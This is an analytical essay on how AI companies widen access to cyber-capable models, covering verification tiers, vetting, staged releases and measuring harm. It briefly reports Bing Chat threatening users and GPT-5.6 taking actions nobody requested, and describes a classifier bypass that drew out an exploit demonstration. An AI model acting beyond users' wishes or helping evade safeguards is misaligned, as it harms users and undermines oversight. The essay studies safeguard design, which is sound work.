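Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access, to its Opus and Sonnet models. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave the makers of critical software access to the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that a single programme with three tiers, all including Mythos, would replace both. Anthropic also runs a programme for life scientists. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had two levels above the default when the company added GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026.

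| Programme or tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing security work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Break-in tests, writing exploits, and everything Anthropic bans in all tiers |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test security by attacking it, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Attacks on critical infrastructure, even as tests, and everything banned in all tiers |
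| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | Break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Everything banned in all tiers |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Professional biology research with Mythos | Whatever safeguards outside the life sciences block |
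| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, finding flaws, checking patches | Stealing passwords, deploying malware, attacking third parties |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised break-in tests and attacks in controlled settings | Malicious or unauthorised work |

In all its cybersecurity tiers, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its biology safeguards also stay on, so a bank's security team gets no extra help with virology.

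The rules are less clear for some activities that fall between these bans and ordinary testing. The September approval email said that Anthropic would keep blocking work on command-and-control infrastructure, the systems attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. The October list of bans doesn't mention it. Red teams, which imitate real attackers, often need such systems, and the help page doesn't say whether the higher tiers allow this work.

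Anthropic asks for more evidence for higher tiers. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without that or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

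Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access, the loosest tier. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. Existing Glasswing members, which include software and chip companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, move into the tier without reapproval for current models, according to the earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Some organisations will therefore get access without meeting the requirements for new applicants.

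Neither company gives a participant count on its programme pages. The closest figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which reported in June that the 150 would join about 50 existing participants. If all 200 moved into Specialized Access with one approved account each, the limit of 25 users per account would allow at most 5,000 people.

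### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic has given fewer details about its access programme for life scientists, and has not announced detailed entry requirements or the number of participants. It developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. They use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all of Anthropic's other safeguards stay in place. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the current version.

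Being a scientist does not by itself qualify someone for looser rules. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, starting with people who run laboratories at universities or nonprofit institutions. It verified their positions but still limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. The check was not strict enough for access to Mythos, which makes sense because wrongly approving someone for Mythos could do much more harm than wrongly giving them a discount.

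OpenAI also has a biology programme, and it checks who applicants are, whether they can apply on their institution's behalf, and whether their research purpose fits the institution's mission. A crop science institute that wanted help with human viruses would presumably have to explain why.

### OpenAI's newer tiers

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had renamed its cybersecurity programme Daybreak Trusted Access and divided it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for advanced testing. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

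OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027, and until then only customers who already had it can use it. All Red organisations are eligible for its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Red approval to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who never applied. This lets OpenAI keep its strictest settings on a new model without taking anything away from people it has already approved, though a researcher who expected approval to carry over may be disappointed.

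### Giving users the patch without the model

A company can also let customers benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do this.

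Claude Security, a tool for business customers, uses Mythos to scan code the customer selects for flaws. For each flaw, it returns the type, ratings for severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. The customer can then work on the fix in Claude Code using only the models their organisation already has, so a scan doesn't let them prompt Mythos themselves. A person has to approve every patch.

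Anthropic also lets approved security firms do the same for their clients. A firm's staff use Claude and review the results, and the client gets a finished report or corrected code. Since October, Anthropic has accepted applications for some defensive products that customers operate themselves, if the customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

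These restrictions rule out many ways of misusing the model, but a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository, and a bank may run the same program. The patch can also help an attacker, because it shows which lines were unsafe.

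Some of this risk would exist without Claude Security, because anyone can now search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1. The main protection Claude Security now adds is that customers can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an attack.

Output-only access is also too narrow for much security work. A hospital that discovers an intruder in its network needs to ask new questions as evidence comes in, and a list of suggested patches won't show which machines the intruder has reached. Someone has to have access to the model itself for this kind of work.

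### When approved users misuse their access

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a security consultant with a clean record, but she could still break into a former employer's network next month.

OpenAI acknowledges that wider access depends on knowing who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its own demonstration shows how hard it is to confirm authorisation. The request to GPT-5.5-Cyber names a live server but includes no proof that the user may attack it, and the model complies. The target was a test system. With a real customer, OpenAI would be relying on its vetting, the customer's agreement to attack only authorised systems, and monitoring.

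Monitoring is weaker when the AI company holds less data. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default, but lets eligible customers with an existing exemption go without it. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will run automated checks on data that customers store themselves. By default, the customer's own staff will do any human review. This could work well against a rogue employee, whose employer has good reason to investigate, but it offers less protection if the employer is behind the misuse.

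The companies' programme pages describe no confirmed misuse by approved users, and they don't include the number of approvals either company has withdrawn. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic's three tiers are only two months old and a skilled tester's misuse could look very much like normal work.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Even perfect vetting would fail if criminals could steal approved accounts. In the earlier numerical example, vetting reduced the share of harmful requests to about one in 8,900. If thieves control one approved account in 1,000 and use it as heavily as its owner would have, the share rises to about one in 900. That is above the threshold of one in 2,000, so the company should go back to blocking everyone.

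Both companies have responded with stricter login rules. In June 2026, OpenAI began requiring individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use phishing-resistant logins. These logins, which often use a physical key or a passkey stored on a device, won't work on a fake website. OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

Anthropic's Defense Access allows ordinary multi-factor login until 15 December 2026. It also allows API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) if they expire within seven days. A thief who copies a new key could use it for up to a week. For the higher tiers, organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. An organisation could lie about this, though it would risk losing access.

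Seat limits discourage organisations from sharing access. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it removes enough people. For small businesses on Claude's Team plan, however, Defense Access applies to every user, so an office manager gets it along with the security staff. Anthropic advises customers not to give access to employees who don't do security work, but these businesses can't follow that advice without opening a separate account.

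People could also use fake identities to get verified. Anthropic says that companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Those are ordinary accounts, and faking a passport and a live selfie for each one would be harder. But an attacker seeking exploits may need only one approved account.

### The people left out

A freelance penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, can pass every identity check and still get no help with the break-ins themselves, because Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red are open only to organisations. Anthropic may also require a new two-person firm without a recognised credential to wait until its registration is a year old.

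Some teams can't solve the problem by waiting. The earlier version of Anthropic's help page says the company considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over access and whether the capabilities could end up elsewhere. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but acting on them can exclude an honest team because of its country or clients, even though hospitals in that country face the same criminals as hospitals in the United States.

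Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, but it says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad. Its earlier expansion of Glasswing, in June, covered more than fifteen countries.

Smaller organisations can also lose out if programme members learn about flaws and can't warn anyone else. Quartz (2026) reported in May that US Representative Josh Gottheimer had objected to contracts that might prevent such warnings. Anthropic changed its rules so that members could share important findings outside the programme, but this didn't give smaller teams access to the model.

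Anthropic's other answers are more practical. Individuals can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan and, if rejected, reapply after seven days. A small company can hire an approved firm. For open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits and offers free security scans. These measures don't give the freelance tester a model that will help with a break-in test, but they do reach many people who mainly need their software fixed.

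### Evidence of benefit

Large organisations given looser safeguards have found many security flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times greater, because its figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

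Even the lower figure is large, but it doesn't show how many flaws the partners, which include some of the world's best-equipped technology companies, would have found without Mythos. It is also weak evidence of the benefit of approving an independent researcher for Defense Access, and it doesn't separate the effect of looser safeguards from that of a better model. Fable 5.1 has since made part of the benefit available for source code without any verification.

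A flaw also stays dangerous until someone fixes it. When it announced its free scans in October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Counting the patches users had installed, rather than the vulnerabilities found, would give better evidence that the programme had made them safer.

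## The order in which access is widened

A company that has decided who may have looser safeguards still has to choose the order in which people get them. The order affects how much the company learns along the way and how many people a mistake reaches.

### What a company can widen

Access has at least five dimensions, and a company can stage each of them separately:

| Dimension | Narrower | Wider |
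|---|---|---|
| Number of users | About 20 companies try OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone can use it |
| Type of user | Makers of critical software use Anthropic's Mythos | Power, water and healthcare organisations use it too |
| Permitted tasks | Fable 5 debugs code | Fable 5.1 also searches source code for security holes |
| Product | Claude Security hands customers a patch | Customers prompt Mythos themselves |
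| Agent's freedom | A coding agent asks before each command | It runs commands on its own |

A company can loosen a model's refusals while tightening the access it gives an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests, it also began moving Codex users off the mode that gives the agent full access. OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Vetting users doesn't address misalignment, because the model may do something nobody asked for.

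Widening access in one way at a time makes it easier to trace a later rise in harm to its cause. Suppose a coding agent has 10,000 users, and five of them a week report that it deleted files they wanted. The company then opens the agent to 100,000 people and, in the same week, lets it run commands without asking. Reports rise to 80 a week. At the old rate, 100,000 users would account for 50 of them. The other 30 could come from new users who give vaguer instructions or from the agent running commands without asking, so the company doesn't know which change to undo. If it had added the new users first and seen reports settle at 50, a later jump to 80 would have pointed to the second change.

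Even then the company could be wrong, because misusers may need two months to discover what an earlier step made possible, and by then the company has taken another step. To avoid this, a company could observe each change for eight weeks before making the next, but five changes would then take 40 weeks, which is longer than most models stay current. Companies therefore tend to bundle changes, or give different changes to different groups of users and compare the results.

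### GPT-2 and Bing Chat

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, and once it did, it couldn't control who used them or for what. It therefore staged the release by model size, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

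Each stage was meant to give OpenAI and outside researchers a few months to look for misuse and work on detecting machine-written text. Some of this worked. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported that readers rated text from the three larger versions 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, so the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it. A detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

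OpenAI learned much less about misuse from the stages. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but it couldn't see what people did with a model on their own computers. And in August, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI no longer controlled whether the last stage happened.

Microsoft's release of Bing Chat is a better example of staging because Microsoft could see the conversations and reverse each step. It opened the chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot made threats or, in one case, declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to adopt the user's tone. It also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people chatting with a search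 engine for entertainment.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a turn is a question and its answer) and each user to 50 turns a day. This made little difference to most people, because by Microsoft's count the great majority found their answer within five turns. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, and by June it had raised them in several more steps to 30 and 300.

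The opening preview served its purpose by exposing a problem that Microsoft's own testers had missed. The later steps were meant to find out how long a conversation could safely run, and Microsoft raised the limit sixfold without another scandal on the same scale. But during that time it also updated the model and, from March, let users choose between three conversational styles. The lack of another such scandal therefore doesn't show whether 30 turns would have been safe with the February version.

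### Defenders first

Anthropic staged its Mythos models mainly by type of user. In early April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards.

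The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixing flaws took longer, especially in open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic expected more patches, because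 most of the reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced. But maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Meanwhile, business customers using Claude Security had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. They were repairing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. This suggests that early access to a better model helps a project much less if nobody is free to write and test the patches.

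On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that general access would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release.

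The two announcements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic lowered its requirements. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched were strong, but the biology block showed that they were imprecise. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so some of the progress may have come late.

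Anthropic had tied the release to safeguards, not to the number of flaws defenders had fixed. The industry's usual deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days, so a maintainer who received a report on 22 May might have been working on it until 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 came out. The cybersecurity block was meant to cover that period by keeping the model's most dangerous skills out of the public release.

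The defenders' head start therefore ended at different times for different tasks. Everyone could use a Mythos-class model for ordinary programming after about nine weeks. In September, about 21 weeks after Glasswing began, everyone could also use one to search source code, but Fable 5.1 still refused to write exploits.

### How long a head start should last

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the best length for a head start. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the other players respond. The leader is an AI company with a new model, and the other players are a defender and an attacker.

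The company moves first and chooses a number of weeks, W. If W is zero, both sides get the new model immediately. If W is 12, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker stays on the previous model for 12 weeks. The company can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game.

The defender and attacker then race over one, two or three software flaws, and each takes one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to build an exploit, either by finding the flaw or by waiting for the patch and working backwards from it. Each week the attacker uses a finished exploit, it does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

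Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on which AI model the player has. Landolt and colleagues start from the final week and work backwards to find both sides' best play, repeat this for every possible W, and pick the one with the highest payoff for the company:

payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Applying this to their estimated probabilities for a single flaw, and ignoring attackers who work backwards from patches, gives the following averages when both sides have the same model:

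| Model | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better models speed up the attacker more than the defender. With GPT-4o the patch ships before the exploit is ready, but with Mythos Preview the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch. Users also don't install patches any faster. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22.

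If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch ships after about 10 weeks and the exploit takes about 12. The defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. In this model, the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level, because a gap can change whether the patch or the exploit comes first, while raising the level for both sides only speeds both up. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone doesn't help either, because it creates no gap.

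The best head start for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is typically 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Landolt and colleagues also varied the probabilities at random, 150 times for each of four model upgrades, and a head start of some length was better than none in 80% to 95% of the runs.

The general conclusion is plausible, since a head start should help whichever side would otherwise finish second. The number of weeks is much less reliable. Adding a single flaw doubled it, and Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws. The number also depends on a weekly delay penalty of 0.05, which Landolt and colleagues chose from the range where the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. With that penalty, a 24-week head start improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and incurs a total delay penalty of 1.2. If the weekly penalty were three times as large, the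 total would be 3.6, and the company would do better to release the model at once than to wait 24 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the success probabilities by giving GPT-5.1 benchmark results and system cards and having it answer as five security experts. The five probably share the model's blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence. The random variation in the 150 runs reflected only how much the five experts' estimates differed.

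At least one of the panel's estimates looks far too low. The panel gave an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, which implies an average of about three and a half weeks. Axios reported Anthropic's finding that the model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in Windows, and *The Oracle's Gambit* says that the time from patch to exploit has fallen to hours. The Windows exploit is a single result, not an average, but the difference is very large. If attackers can do this within a day using the previous model, keeping the new one from them gains much less time than it does in the game.

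The game also assumes that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities once it is public, whereas Fable 5 was released with blocks. It has only one defender, who always has early access, but a hospital outside Glasswing had to wait for its suppliers to send patches, however good the suppliers' model was.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models to about 20 companies, a first stage that it hadn't wanted but that the US government had requested. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports.

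OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. Sam Altman had already told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI went along with the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

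Its complaint about defenders is fair. A head start helps only if it goes to people who will use it to fix things, and Quartz noted that OpenAI didn't name the companies, so outsiders couldn't judge whether they were the right ones. Other critics objected to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules". A company under such a system can't plan its next stage because it doesn't know what result would allow it to proceed.

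During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman described the process to CNBC as a back and forth in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

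Accounts differ on who made that decision. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official replied that no permission was required and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. If the official was right, OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June.

The July launch widened access in several ways at once. The users went from a handful of vetted partner organisations to the general public, and ChatGPT was added to the API and Codex. OpenAI kept the permitted tasks narrow to compensate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, and OpenAI said it would reduce the safeguards' effect on harmless users as it learned from real use.

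The next widening, in August, was for vetted security professionals. OpenAI published how often different versions complete advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| Sol for users with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue access removes OpenAI's separate cybersecurity filters, but this made almost no difference for these requests. Sol's own training presumably caused nearly all the refusals, the reverse of what Wintermute and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 and biology. The very large increase in access for offensive work came with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

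### What a pilot can't show

OpenAI wanted the June preview to test whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty cleared companies are a good test of whether legitimate work gets done, but they provide little evidence about misuse because they have no reason to attack anyone and a lot to lose if they try. Expanding the pilot to two thousand companies that had passed the same check wouldn't solve this, because they would be just as unlikely to include a ransomware gang.

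Glasswing was also limited as a rehearsal for Fable 5. Its partners used Mythos with fewer safeguards, so their nine weeks of work could reveal very little about the classifiers that would later safeguard public use, though it could reveal a great deal about the model.

The first public crisis over those classifiers came within three days of the launch. The bypass that Amazon researchers reported had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Quartz, Anthropic got about 90 minutes' warning. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

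The bypass was minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. But the episode still exposes a weakness in relying on pilots, because a pilot without the classifiers could never have revealed the bypass. It also shows that someone doesn't have to be a criminal to find a bypass, since Amazon is a Glasswing partner. Vetted people can test a safeguard well if someone asks them to attack it instead of doing their usual work.

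OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time for this kind of testing, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of request. That is equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for about 80 years. Human experts also kept attacking the safeguards during the preview. Such testing is the best available substitute for real attackers, but real attackers have goals the testers may not think of, and they keep attacking after the testers' contracts end.

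Replaying old conversations also covers some of what the pilot misses. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used automated grading to look for violations. Unlike the pilot, this sample included ordinary members of the public, some of whom presumably meant harm. From the results, OpenAI predicted that answers violating the rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

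But the people in those conversations were writing to GPT-5.5, so the data doesn't include anyone who had given up on it as a hacking tool but would try again with a better model. Replaying a single answer also can't show what the user would have asked next.

Pilots are much better at finding accidental failures, such as Bing Chat's. They should be particularly useful for agents. OpenAI found in testing that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, although it rarely did so. Honest programmers working on messy projects are well placed to discover how much damage this does.

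### Wide blocks for everyone, or few blocks for a few

No pilot can fully show how people will use a model, so a company has to decide how much to allow when it opens the model to the public. It can launch broadly while blocking a wide range of requests and narrow the blocks later, or launch to a small group with few blocks and add people later. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic did both with one model, releasing it as Fable 5 to everyone and as Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

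The broad launch got the model to most users sooner. It also let Anthropic see what strangers try to do, which Glasswing couldn't. Even blocked requests show what people want and how they rephrase it after a refusal. Anthropic could then relax one subject at a time for users it already had. The August biology update did this fairly cleanly, since the model stayed the same. The September change to source-code searches arrived with a new model, so if attacks had risen that autumn, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether the change or the new model was responsible.

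The broad approach has two serious drawbacks. The blocks restrict whole professions, as biologists found in June. Safety also depends entirely on the blocks working, because a bypass that works for one member of the public works for all of them.

Starting with a small group and few blocks makes more sense when the useful work is dangerous. A security team may have to exploit a flaw to confirm it is real, and no classifier can allow that while blocking the same request from a thief. Any problem would also arise among a few hundred organisations known to the company. The drawback is that the company can't then reach a general release just by adding users, because at some point it has to install blocks that the small group never tested. Anthropic was in this position that June.

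For a general-purpose model, launching broadly with wide blocks looks like the better first step, provided that capable people have first spent weeks attacking the blocks. Vetted access with fewer blocks is a good addition for specialists whom the wide blocks shut out. OpenAI's June preview combined few users with wide blocks. That exposed the fewest people to harm but was the slowest way to learn, and if made permanent, it would have kept the model from nearly everyone who could use it safely.

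The pace of widening matters because other developers are building similar models. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. An organisation near the end of a long queue could face attackers using one of those models before it gets access itself.

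## Measuring harm after a safeguard is relaxed

When a company relaxes a safeguard, it needs to find out whether harm rises and by how much. It has to start measuring harm before the change, because a baseline is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### What to record

Take the chatbot whose maker decides to let it discuss doses of sleeping pills. The maker could keep six records, starting a few weeks before the change:

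| Record | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | The chatbot agrees that a dangerous dose is fine | Graders may not recognise the harm |
| Attempted misuse | A user asks how to drug someone secretly | The count rises when detection improves |
| Repeat offenders | A banned user returns with three new accounts | The company has to link the accounts |
| User reports | A mother complains about an answer her son got | Users may not realise an answer was wrong |
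| Harm outside the product | A poison centre treats someone who followed the advice | The patient may not mention the chatbot |
| Wrongful blocks | The chatbot still refuses a nurse's question | Users who give up don't complain |

The maker needs to track the total number of harmful answers as well as the rate. If harmful answers go from 50 in a million conversations to 80 in two million, the rate falls from 5 to 4 per 100,000, but 30 more answers have put someone at risk. The maker also needs to know who received them. If one person obtained 40 of the 50, banning that person may solve most of the problem, but if 50 people got one each, the safeguard itself probably has a flaw.

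Graders also need a way to judge how bad an answer is. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) gives a refusal a harm score of zero. Graders give any other answer to a harmful request three ratings from 0 to 4, for how specific, usable and convincing the harmful content is, and divide the sum by 12. An answer rated 3, 2 and 4 scores 0.75, while a vague and useless one might score 0.1. The method's weak point is deciding whether an answer is a refusal. If a chatbot apologises and then gives a dangerous dose anyway, a grader who looks only at the apology will score the answer zero.

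Automated graders also fail to judge some answers. In Eslamimehr's own experiment, ten models returned 794 answers, but grading succeeded on only 375 of them, and no human checked the results. If a company's grader fails most often on the most harmful answers, the company will underestimate the harm.

A harmful answer goes uncounted when both the safeguard and the monitoring miss it. If each misses 1% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. But a company may build the two from the same training data. Eslamimehr shows that if some shared weakness defeats both in a fraction γ of cases, the chance that both miss can be as high as

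γ + (1 − γ) × (first miss rate × second miss rate)

With γ at 0.5%, that is about 0.51%, roughly fifty times the figure for unrelated mistakes. Monitoring therefore works better if it uses a different model, or people, rather than just rerunning the blocking classifier.

### Why fewer refusals don't mean less harm

A fall in refusals shows that relaxing a safeguard took effect, but not whether it led to more harm, because the harm comes from requests the model answers. For example, the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks didn't show whether Anthropic had let more harm through. A company may still be tempted to report such a fall as evidence that the change went well, since refusals are easy to count.

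Refusals can also fall for reasons unrelated to the change in the safeguard. Biologists may give up on the product, and people trying to misuse it may learn which wording avoids a refusal. To learn whether wrongful blocks have fallen, the company has to read random samples of requests refused before and after the change and judge how many deserved an answer.

### A group kept on the old rules

Comparing the months before and after a change can mislead, because other things change too. Suppose that after the sleeping-pill change, conversations in which a user mentions having taken too many pills rise from 40 to 60 per million. The change may have caused the rise, but so may a popular television drama about an overdose. If the company has kept a random tenth of its users on the old rules, it can compare their rate with everyone else's. If their rate also rose to about 60, the drama is the more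 likely explanation. If it stayed at 40, the company should suspect its own change.

Software companies routinely use canary testing to detect harm from a software change. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix randomly assigns a small share of users or traffic to either a new version of its software or a copy of the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the new version.

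They also warn against comparing only averages. The average wait for a streamed film to start can stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer, and those viewers are the most likely to cancel. Similarly, a chatbot with a relaxed safeguard could give thousands of slightly better answers and five lethal ones, with almost no effect on its average harm score. The company should separately compare the worst answers from before and after the change.

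Control groups are hard to maintain when a safeguard is relaxed for only some accounts. A misuser assigned the old rules can open new accounts until one gets the looser rules, and people with the looser rules share answers with friends who are still under the old ones. Assigning whole organisations instead of accounts reduces these problems but leaves fewer units to compare.

With verified access, the problem is that vetted users differ from everyone else. A lower misuse rate among Mythos users than among Fable users might show only that the vetting worked. A company could get a fairer comparison by approving a batch of applicants and randomly choosing half to start four weeks later.

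### What a clean record can rule out

A company often finds no severe harm in the first weeks after relaxing a safeguard. How reassuring this is depends on the number of conversations.

If severe events occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

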